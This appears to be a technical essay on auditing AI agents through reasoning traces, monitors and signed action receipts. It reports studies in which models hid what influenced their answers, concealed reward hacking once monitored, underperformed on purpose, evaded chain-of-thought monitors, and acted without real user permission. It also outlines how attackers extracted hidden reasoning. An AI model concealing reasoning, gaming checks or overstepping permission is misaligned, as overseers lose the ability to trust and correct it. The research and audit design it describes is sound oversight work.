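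4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The method follows Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

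Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and 69.7% of the traces from those cases contained an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not reliably higher for larger models.

The higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the increase comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

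The result also depends on who judges the traces. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched the traces for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. A panel of three models then judged the traces that had no match.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
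|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion moves from second-lowest to highest, probably because models often mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) avoids this problem by using three labels: the trace never mentions the hint, mentions it without relying on it, or uses it as a reason. The distinction matters to an auditor because a trace containing "the email asks for payment" shows that the agent read the email, but not that it would have refused to pay otherwise.

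As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, models were least open about hints that exerted social pressure and most open about hints that involved breaking a rule. If that carries over to agents, a trace may be more likely to mention a stolen password than a polite request that appeared to come from a manager. But the tests used exam questions with one-sentence hints, and an agent's work is longer and more varied.

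### One run or five hundred

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the hint caused the change. Young chose settings that reduce this variation but ran each version of a question only once. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a more careful design for three small models. Two of them answer each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of three hints, and the third answers 200 times under each condition. The hints attribute the same answer to a professor, a friend or a dog. A dog's opinion has no bearing on the right answer, so any shift it causes comes from suggestion alone.

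Rerunning the agent gives only a probability that the email caused a particular payment. Suppose an agent makes the duplicate payment in 20 of 100 reruns without the email and 60 of 100 with it. If the email never discourages payment, it accounts for 40 of those 60 payments, so the chance that it caused the payment the customer is disputing is about two in three. More reruns would make that estimate more precise, but they could not establish whether the email caused the disputed payment.

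*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same comparison to test explanations. The researchers show a model its own transcript, ask whether removing the hint would change its answer, and compare its reply with what happens when they remove the hint. Training models to make such predictions on other tasks improved their accuracy on this one, bringing them close to or level with Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same transcript. In that test, a model explaining itself had no clear advantage over a good outside reader.

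Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model's separate answers contradict each other. If a model says yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its justifications is unsound. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for such contradictions and finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

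### What a reader gains from the reasoning

Even an unfaithful trace may help a reader detect misconduct. In December 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests that measure how much. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The questions are of three kinds:

- Did a hint or another planted change influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, for example which theorem did it use in a proof?
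- Does the work have a particular property, such as cheating on a coding task?

OpenAI used these tests in September 2026 to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One monitor received only the reasoning, a second received only the actions and outputs, and a third received everything. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

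Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better the more the model wrote. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking of monitors for looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In some examples, the reasoning included a link to the hint but the final answer left it out.

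Young found a similar gap. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company that keeps only the agent's final explanation may therefore lose most of the evidence about what influenced the agent.

These comparisons probably overstate somewhat the advantage of reading the trace over seeing only the actions. In many of the tests the "action" is an answer to a question, which can show little about its cause. A payment has an amount, a payee, a time and a history of earlier calls, so a reader who sees only the actions has more evidence about why the agent made it.

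The reasoning trace helps most when an agent's actions could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI expects monitors to catch many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. It is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model that did badly on a test lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reasoning improved detection when agents revealed in their reasoning a side task that their tool calls did not show.

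The best example for authorisation comes from AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model often asked the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A log of its actions would show a request, a reply and then the action, which could look like an honest misunderstanding. But in some cases the model had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. The lack of permission is enough to show that the action was unauthorised, but only the reasoning suggests that the agent knew the user had not replied.

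Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, said that the work would have been greatly hampered without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

### False alarms and confused monitors

Reasoning can also make innocent work look suspicious. On one set of coding tasks, the monitor wrongly suspected GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's reasoning included shortcuts it had tried and then reversed. An auditor who found "I could skip the duplicate check" in a payment agent's trace would need to check whether the agent skipped it.

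Another OpenAI test checks whether an agent obtained the user's consent before acting. Most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than hidden reasoning. In some cases, approval came in a later message that the monitor did not have access to. In others, the monitor and grader differed on which file operation needed consent. In two further cases, the monitor could not determine whether approval came before the code ran, or which step required it. A decision receipt that names the exact action and is tied to a one-time code would resolve most of these questions without anyone interpreting the agent's prose.

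A monitor also has to look for the right kind of misconduct. OpenAI told models to do badly on a multiple-choice test on purpose. A monitor built to spot deliberate underperformance caught nearly every case involving GPT-5.6 Sol from the reasoning alone, even when the model was told to avoid detection. OpenAI's general misconduct monitor, which could see the reasoning and everything else except the instruction to underperform, caught almost none.

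### What the traces left out

The strongest evidence against relying on traces comes from the same system card. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures of how much its reasoning reveals, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

It persisted in a test where the planted change was a patient's opinion in a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to it. A reviewer reading this trace would find a complete and sensible argument that omitted the real influence. Astra's final answers in that test still acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in other models, so a company should keep both the reasoning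 and the final answer.

Wording can hide a problem even when nothing is left out. On coding tasks with a constraint that made an honest solution impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra described the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not consider this necessarily deliberate, but it would mislead a hurried reader much as deliberate concealment would.

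Models can also act without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could not complete tasks that required written reasoning while hiding that reasoning from a monitor with access to everything. This finding is reassuring about complicated schemes but much less so about payments, because paying an invoice twice takes hardly any reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems was 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, meaning that it would solve half of the problems that take a person that long. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate Astra's figure.

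Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model with this kind of control could in principle tailor its reasoning to an auditor.

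When OpenAI told Astra to act against the rules and conceal it, monitors that read only the reasoning missed many cases. In one test, mentioning that someone was monitoring the reasoning made the model write less and reduced the detection rate. OpenAI had to instruct the model to misbehave in these tests, so they measure whether it can hide misbehaviour, not how often it would do so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

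Access to the actions made up for much of this. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own services, monitors that had it did significantly better than monitors that read only the reasoning, whereas the ordinary tests had the opposite result. A specialised monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. Reasoning therefore adds most when the model has no incentive to hide it, and a record of actions is a safer foundation if the model might have such an incentive.

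### Reading the model's internal activity

Besides its written trace, a model's activations may offer evidence of why it acted. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them into text. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, on the idea that this requires a description to contain real information.

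Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but declined on ethical grounds. Its reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, these descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it in most of them. These results show that the model left something out of its reasoning, but they don't show that it made up what it wrote.

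The descriptions also need checking. Training does not explicitly reward them for being true or even readable, so a clear description could still be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on practical safety work, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

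Few auditors could use these tools today, because a company that uses a model through a provider's service normally receives text, not activations. The provider could recompute the activations later if it still had the same model and the complete session, which is another reason to keep sessions after a serious incident. Companies that run open models themselves have more options, because Anthropic's researchers released their training code and translators for some of those models.

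### A lead, corroboration or proof

A trace is most useful to an auditor as a lead. If the agent wrote that it settled the balance because of an instruction in an email, the auditor can examine that email, look for other payments that followed it, and rerun the agent without it. The lead is worth following even if the trace is unfaithful, because checking it takes little effort.

A trace that gives no lead proves much less. Suppose there are 200 duplicate payments and an email caused 100 of them. If traces mention such an influence 70% of the time, which is Young's average, 30 of those 100 traces will omit the email. Assuming the other 100 traces never wrongly cite an email, 130 traces won't mention one, and 30 of those payments (23%) happened because of it. The figure would be about 9% at the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and about 38% at the rate for Seed-1.6-Flash. These rates come from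 exam questions and may not apply to payments, but the comparison shows that an auditor cannot interpret a missing mention without knowing how often that particular model mentions such influences.

A trace can corroborate other evidence if it adds something the auditor can check independently. If the agent wrote that the register showed the invoice as paid, and the log records that it had just read that entry, together these are good evidence that the agent had the information when it made the payment. An innocent explanation in a trace deserves less weight. Mythos 5's repeated statements that its target was simulated were a poor guide to what it would do when the evidence changed.

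A trace alone should not count as proof of why an agent acted, whether it incriminates the agent or clears it. Controlled reruns are better evidence of cause, but for a single event they too give only a probability.

A record that includes reasoning should therefore label it as the agent's statement and identify the model that wrote it. It should also specify whether the text is the raw trace, a provider's summary or missing, and if it is missing, whether the model wrote nothing or the provider withheld it. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber exercises. Without a label, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent acted without reasoning when the provider had just not supplied it.

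## What disclosing reasoning costs, and how records can seal it

A company can let an agent write a reasoning trace, keep the trace, show it to an authorised reviewer, or publish it. These are separate steps, though arguments about "disclosing" reasoning often treat them as one decision. A trace that the payables agent writes and the harness deletes an hour later carries little risk, while the same text on a public website could permanently expose a supplier's bank details. The main objections concern personal data, trade secrets and the effect on how developers train models, and each applies much more to some steps than to others.

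### Personal data in the trace

An agent that handles private records tends to copy them into its reasoning. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave models 20 invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions. They asked the models whether to share a given field for a particular purpose, such as a restaurant booking, and told them to use placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of traces still contained private data. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer.

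When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points. A company that checked only the answers would see the improvement but miss the increased exposure in the traces.

Newer models have the same problem. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested models that were given the records of three invented people and told not to reveal anyone's data except the logged-in user's. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies exposed a protected record in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. The models were open-weight, and exposure depended heavily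 on the model. The larger Gemma 4 model exposed a record in its reasoning or its answer in only 3% of replies.

Filtering the trace afterwards helps only partly. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several filters and found that none worked best across models. Green and colleagues found that removing private data while the model is still working made the agent less useful.

Full session logs can contain secrets as well as personal data. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of them. Their ledger, which stores no content, contained no such text.

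Even a bare refusal can disclose private information. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, it refused for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who did not, so a refusal suggested a diagnosis. A receipt that contains only "deny" and a specific reason code could leak information in the same way.

### What developers will show, and why

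The leading developers now withhold raw reasoning traces from their customers. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but many current models return no text by default. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes a similar rule, with summaries available only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, also offers only summaries. All three developers return an encrypted version of the reasoning that customers cannot read but can send back to continue a conversation.

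The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI give for showing or withholding raw reasoning have changed. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in 2025, it showed its model's raw reasoning, partly so that users could understand and check the answers. In the period of the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gave safety as the reason for showing only summaries. Both companies now cite distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, as a reason to withhold the raw text.

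Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. Organised campaigns do this through thousands of fake accounts, and the copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Google reported in February 2026 that attackers had tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning. Developers have an obvious commercial interest in arguing against disclosure, but the attacks suggest that the risk is real. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company allows access to raw reasoning from its open-weight models, so it does not object to such access in every case.

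These rules limit what a company can put in its records. If the payables agent runs on one of these hosted models, the company can store a summary and an encrypted block that only the provider can open. On some Claude models, including Fable 5.2, the block works only in the account that created it or a linked one. If an outside auditor loaded the session into a separate account, the service would drop the reasoning.

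The protections also complicate the controlled reruns that investigators need. Suppose an investigator rewrites the suspicious email and reruns the payables agent on Fable 5.2. The service rejects the request if it includes reasoning from after the email, unless the investigator agrees to drop that reasoning. The investigator could still restart the agent from the moment the email arrived.

Distillation takes large numbers of traces, so letting a few named reviewers read the trace of one disputed payment would give a competitor very little. Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse such controlled access after an incident, though it is a strong reason not to publish traces or supply them to every customer, since a distiller can pose as a customer.

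### Why judging the reasoning can spoil it

If a developer penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, training may well teach the model to stop writing down what it is doing rather than to behave better.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2025. They trained a model on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A second model, used as a monitor, could catch much of the cheating because the first wrote its plans openly in its reasoning. The researchers then penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor missed it.

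Later work found subtler versions of the effect. In 2025 Joey Skaf and colleagues penalised particular words in a model's reasoning, and the model learned to use substitutes for them, and also for similar words it had never been penalised for using. The same year, Jacob Drori and colleagues found that training on the final output alone can also make reasoning less informative, because a model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may also learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning. A developer who never scores the trace therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

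Privacy training might have a similar side effect. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) trains models to follow instructions in their reasoning, to address the failure Green and colleagues identified. But a model that can leave out a patient's name when told to may also be better at leaving out an embarrassing motive.

This pressure begins when somebody's opinion of a trace affects training. Reading a trace after an incident does not create it, but publishing traces, or requiring one in every receipt, would give developers a reason to train models to write presentable reasoning.

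| Cost | Writing the trace | Keeping it | Showing it to an authorised reviewer | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal data | low, unless it spills into an answer | moderate, through theft or a court order | limited to what the reviewer sees | severe and permanent |
| Copying by competitors | none | low, unless someone steals many traces | low for a few traces | high |
| Training pressure | none | none | none, unless the findings affect training | indirect but real |

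### Keeping the trace and sealing it

Publishing the agent's reasoning trace carries by far the most risk, and an investigator rarely needs it to be public. The compromise is to keep the trace in a restricted store and put only its digest in the receipt. An auditor can then check an ordinary payment without opening the trace. If the payment turns out to be a duplicate, an investigator can open that one trace and use the digest to confirm that nobody has changed it since the gateway signed the receipt. Without the digest, the company could substitute a tidier explanation months later. Omitting the trace altogether would protect privacy better, but investigators would lose the kind of evidence that AISI found crucial in the GitHub incident.

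A plain digest can reveal the value it is supposed to hide. If a receipt includes the SHA-256 digest of a supplier's eight-digit bank account number, a laptop that computes a million digests a second can try all 100 million possible numbers in 100 seconds and find the one that matches.

The remedy is a salt, a random value that the company adds before computing the digest and then keeps secret. Farley requires salts of at least 16 bytes, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each account number. A reviewer who receives the number and its salt can still recompute the digest. Each field in each receipt should have a fresh salt. Otherwise, two payments to the same account would have the same digest, and a reader could link them.

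### Revealing one field out of four

A company may want to show a reviewer the amount of a payment without revealing the account number or the reasoning. Farley's draft has an optional mode for this that uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines several digests into one. Here H is SHA-256, and each field has its own salt:

```
A    = H(0, "account_number",  salt A, value A)
B    = H(0, "amount_cents",    salt B, 4800000)
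C    = H(0, "beneficiary",     salt C, value C)
D    = H(0, "reasoning_trace", salt D, value D)

AB   = H(1, A, B)
CD   = H(1, C, D)
root = H(1, AB, CD)
```

The gateway signs a receipt that includes only the root. To reveal the amount, the company gives the reviewer the field's name, its value, salt B, its position in the tree, and the digests A and CD. The reviewer computes B from the amount, combines it with A to get AB, and combines that with CD to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the amount is the one the gateway committed to. If the company had claimed 40,000 dollars instead of 48,000, the roots would differ. The reviewer learns nothing useful about the other three fields, because their salts remain secret. The 0 and 1 at the start stop anyone from passing off a combined digest as a field.

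The proof stays small as records grow. It needs two extra digests for four fields and ten for 1,024.

The company still chooses which fields to reveal, so it could show only the flattering ones. Farley limits this by requiring the company to disclose each evidence entry whole or not at all, so it cannot show that a check was "satisfied" while hiding who vouched for it. The draft leaves it to a later version to tie a disclosure to one recipient or make it expire. Until then, a reviewer who receives the amount and its proof can pass both to anyone.

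### Proving compliance without revealing the facts

Sometimes a reviewer only needs to know that the amount was within the limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that hidden data meets a condition without revealing the data. For the supplier payment, the gateway could prove that it has an amount and a salt that produce the digest in the receipt, and that the amount is no more than 50,000 dollars. The reviewer would not learn that the amount was 48,000 dollars.

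Joshua Kroll and colleagues applied this idea to automated decisions in their 2017 article *Accountable Algorithms*. An organisation would first publish a commitment to its rules, similar to a salted digest. It would then prove that each decision followed those rules, though not that the rules were good. Outsiders could check that the organisation had not changed the rules for a particular person, even if the rules had to stay secret, as rules for selecting tax returns to audit might. A payments company might also need secrecy, since a fraudster who knew the limit could stay just under it by asking for 49,900 dollars.

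*Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents. In its example, a bank's compliance officer authorises an agent for 24 hours to forward urgent emails from the chief executive, except those tagged confidential. The details of the authorisation stay with the agent's supplier, and a public log holds their digest. Before forwarding an email, the agent must prove that the action is within the officer's limits. An auditor can later see the digests, signatures, times, decisions and results of the checks, but not the emails, their recipients or the agent's instructions.

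Hasbini puts the time to check everything at 40 to 60 milliseconds and the proof size at 100 to 200 kilobytes. That would be acceptable for payments but not for systems that authorise thousands of actions a second. The time does not include creating the proof, and the reference implementation was unfinished when the paper appeared in May 2026.

The proof covers the email's tag, not its contents, so the agent could forward an untagged confidential email with a valid proof. Farley adds that a proof must refer to the root of one particular receipt, because otherwise someone could reuse it with a different receipt.

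Secrecy also makes refusals less useful. When a hidden condition fails, Hasbini's design normally returns one generic code so that nobody can infer which one failed. That would prevent the kind of leak seen in Qwen3 32B's refusals, but supplier 3310 would not learn that its out-of-date verification had blocked the payment.

Zero-knowledge proofs work for amounts, dates and lists, which software can test against a formula. No comparable formula can test whether an email manipulated the agent, so somebody has to read the trace to find out. The proofs can therefore reduce how often a company unseals a trace, but they cannot remove the need to do so.

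### Different views for different people

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one trace rarely suits everyone who needs to hold an agent to account. They propose separate views that all refer to the same action identifier. Applied to the 48,000-dollar payment, receipt r-1041, the views might look like this:

| Person | What they see | What stays sealed |
|---|---|---|
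| Accounts clerk, who uses the agent | amount, payee, time and whether anyone can still stop the payment | reasoning trace |
| Supplier, whom the payment affects | its own payment, the company responsible and how to dispute it | policy limits and reasoning trace |
| Auditor | full receipt, policy version 7, approvals and verification record | reasoning trace, unless there is cause to open it |
| Incident investigator | full session, including the reasoning trace | data about unrelated people |

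The shared identifier matters most to the supplier, who has no login and could not otherwise specify which action to dispute. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described how to challenge an action. Companies may have unpublished procedures for challenges.

Deleting names is not enough to make a view safe. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of preparing an agent's trace for an engineer, using invented customers and 210 planted faults. After one common method removed identifiers such as email addresses, a diagnostic program handled 140 of the 210 faults correctly, but an attacker could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 traces. Two other methods let the program handle all 210 faults correctly and defeated the same attack. One replaced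 each identity with a consistent pseudonym, and the other gave only the result of a comparison, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer".

With either method Xu and colleagues used, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of 240 traces. Removing certain counts from the comparison version stopped this without reducing the repairs. For a payment, the amount poses the equivalent risk, since a receipt for exactly 48,000 dollars may identify the supplier to anyone who has seen the invoice.

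### Deletion, and who may open the seal

A digest, like a signature, shows that a text has not changed, not that it is true, so sealing a misleading trace only preserves it. The company can prove that a provider's encrypted block is unchanged without knowing what it contains.

Keeping traces for a short time limits the harm if they are stolen, but they have to be kept long enough for problems to surface. Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 only in August, so a 90-day limit would have deleted the record of the session. A company could keep receipts for years and traces for perhaps a year, and suspend deletion for any disputed payment.

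To delete a trace properly, the company must destroy the text, the salt and every copy. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that this includes caches and anything derived from the original. The receipt's signature will still be valid, but its digest will refer to a text that no longer exists, and any question that depended on the trace can no longer be settled. A reviewer could not tell routine deletion from the destruction of evidence, so the company should sign a record of each deletion, with the date and the rule that required it.

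Someone must also have the right to open the seal. If the company that runs the agent holds the only key, it can refuse access or claim to have lost the key when the trace would embarrass it. Hasbini leaves the sealed details with the agent's supplier, which would release them through a separate legal process, but leaves open what happens if the supplier fails. A more reliable arrangement would split the key between the company, its auditor and an independent trustee, so that any two could open a trace and none could open or block it alone. They would need to agree in advance on what justifies opening a trace, because a company already in a dispute has an incentive to define the grounds narrowly.

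## Checking a receipt and replaying the decision

In November an auditor examines receipt r-1041, for the 48,000-dollar payment to supplier 2207, to find out whether the payments gateway was right to allow it. The auditor does the checks in order because each relies on the ones before it.

1. Obtain the gateway's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as a directory that the company published before any dispute. Anyone can create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt and attach the matching public key.
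2. Check the signature. If the check fails, either somebody has changed the receipt or a different key signed it.
3. Find the entry for r-1041 in the gateway's log, confirm that the hash chain is intact up to that point, and compare every field that appears in both.
4. Obtain the text of policy version 7 and the supplier register's entry from 28 August, compute their digests, and compare them with the digests in the receipt.
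5. Replay the policy on the recorded inputs. The amount is below 50,000 dollars and the verification was 17 days old, so the result should be "allow", with the same reason code.
6. Compare the authorised action with the outcome. The bank should show one transfer of 48,000 dollars to supplier 2207 between 10:02 and 10:17, and the transfer service's record should contain the digest of the same one-time code.

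A mismatch at step 5 suggests a fault in the gateway or an unrecorded input, while one at step 6 suggests a problem between the gateway and the bank.

### Signed receipts that contradict their own log

A valid signature already shows that the gateway's key signed the receipt, so step 3 can look redundant. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a verifier skips part of that step. CATP checks the actions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It writes each decision to disk before letting the action run, and can later issue a signed receipt that copies fields from the log entry.

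Zhou prepared 13 test cases, all with valid signatures, and recorded in advance whether the verifier should accept each one. One was sound, and the rest had faults such as a missing log extract or a field that disagreed with the log. CATP's verifier gave the expected answer in eight cases. It wrongly accepted the other five, in which the decision, tool, reason, matched rule or timestamp contradicted the log entry. It could therefore accept a receipt that read "allow" when the log entry read "deny". After Zhou added the five missing comparisons, the verifier gave the expected answer in all 13 cases on the same files.

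Zhou signed these receipts with a key that the verifier trusted, so no outsider could have made them. In practice, a bug in the issuing software or a dishonest insider could cause the same contradiction. The verifier now catches these five faults, but 13 cases cannot rule out others.

### Two commands, one digest

Comparing fields doesn't help if the log entry is ambiguous. Before CATP computes a digest, an adapter translates each agent's calls into a common form. The adapter for Codex joined a command's arguments with spaces. Zhou gave that adapter two versions of a command that prints text, one with the single argument "a b" and one with two arguments, "a" and "b". The first prints "a b" and the second prints "ab", but the adapter turned both into the same text, so they had the same digest.

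The difference had disappeared before hashing, so the hash function was not at fault. Zhou used constructed inputs and did not show that the current version of Codex sends such commands or that an attacker could exploit them. If a payments adapter dropped the currency, transfers of 48,000 dollars and 48,000 euros would likewise have the same digest.

Adapters can also change a policy's decision. A rule against writing to a folder called "secrets" blocked a test write in Claude Code's format but allowed one in Codex's, because Codex sends the edit as a block of text with no separate field for the file's location. A replay that started from the adapter's translated call would repeat the error. The receipt should therefore identify the adapter's version, and a reviewer who has the original call should replay the decision from that call.

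### Deleted entries, and what the reviewer has to trust

A hash chain exposes changes to old entries but not the removal of the newest ones, because the shortened chain is still consistent. To detect such removals, an outside party can keep a checkpoint, which is a digest of the whole log up to a certain entry. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints at entries 200 and 400.

| What happened to the log | Check of the log alone | Check against the checkpoint at 400 |
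|---|---|---|
| Nothing | accepts | accepts |
| Last 50 entries deleted, leaving 550 | accepts | accepts |
| Last 250 entries deleted, leaving 350 | accepts | detects the deletion |
| Entry 100 altered | detects the change | detects the change |

All entries since the last checkpoint, 200 in this test, are therefore exposed. CATP prepares checkpoints but does not publish them, so a company has to arrange publication itself. Checkpoints also can't reveal actions that nobody recorded.

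CATP's evidence depends on the agent's software calling CATP before each action and obeying any refusal. The reviewer also has to trust CATP, the operating system and whoever holds the signing key. In eight scripted tests with the real Claude Code and Codex programs, every allowed action ran and no refused action did. But Zhou also found that a logging tool placed between Codex and CATP broke refusals by passing on CATP's answer too late. A log from such a set-up could record "deny" for an action that ran.

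### What the checks cost

CATP's checks added a median of about 85 milliseconds per action for both agents. Issuing a receipt took about 184 milliseconds, and verifying it later took about 174. These times are short compared with the time a model takes to respond, and verification doesn't delay the agent.

Nian and colleagues report 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, about a tenth of CATP's figure, but the two figures measure different work. The Aegis figure covers extracting the call's contents, a network request, classifying the call and evaluating the policy. The published list of what it includes does not mention storage. CATP's figure covers loading and evaluating the policy, then saving the action and the log entry to disk, which must finish before the action can run. Zhou also subtracted the roughly 145 milliseconds that CATP's program takes to start without a policy, so the full wait was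 about 230 milliseconds. Neither study tested both systems on the same machine.

*Governed MCP* (2026) runs its checks in the operating system's kernel. Its rule checks and log entry took about 11 microseconds in total, while a check that used a model took 358 milliseconds. A buyer comparing products should ask whether the quoted time includes writing the record to disk and any call to a model.

### How one missing field blocks a whole class of rules

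Step 5 is possible only if the records contain what the policy needs. Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let *F* be the set of fields that a policy requires, and *R* the set of fields that a reviewer can recover from all the relevant records. The policy is decidable only if

*F* ⊆ *R*

If any field in *F* is missing from *R*, the verdict is undecidable, however long the log. For version 7, *F* contains the amount, the payment date and the date of the supplier's last verification. Leaving out the verification date makes the verdict undecidable for version 7 and for every other rule that uses that date, such as one requiring extra approval for suppliers verified within the past week.

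The proposition is slightly too strong, because a missing field doesn't always hide a violation. If a receipt shows a payment of 58,000 dollars, the payment broke version 7 whatever the verification date was, since failing one condition is enough. If a rule's conditions must all hold, a missing field still prevents a reviewer from confirming compliance. A company should therefore list the fields each rule needs before it chooses a receipt format.

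### Replaying a decision made by rules

AgentBound, a design by Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes replay the main purpose of the receipt. It consults three sources before each action:

- the delegation, which sets out what the agent may access
- the owner's signed rules, such as when a person must review an action
- a contract from the service that the agent wants to use, which describes what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it

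Each source returns permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive answer becomes the final decision. The receipt records the action, each answer, the final decision and the versions of all three documents, along with a digest of the owner's rules. A reviewer can fetch those versions, run the action through them again and compare the results. Because the rules are deterministic, any mismatch means the decision, the record or the replay is wrong.

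In the paper's example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The delegation permits it, version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, and the final decision is "review". But the example receipt omits the result of the service contract check, which the full format requires. If that result was "deny", the final decision should also have been "deny", so a reviewer could not confirm the final decision from this receipt alone.

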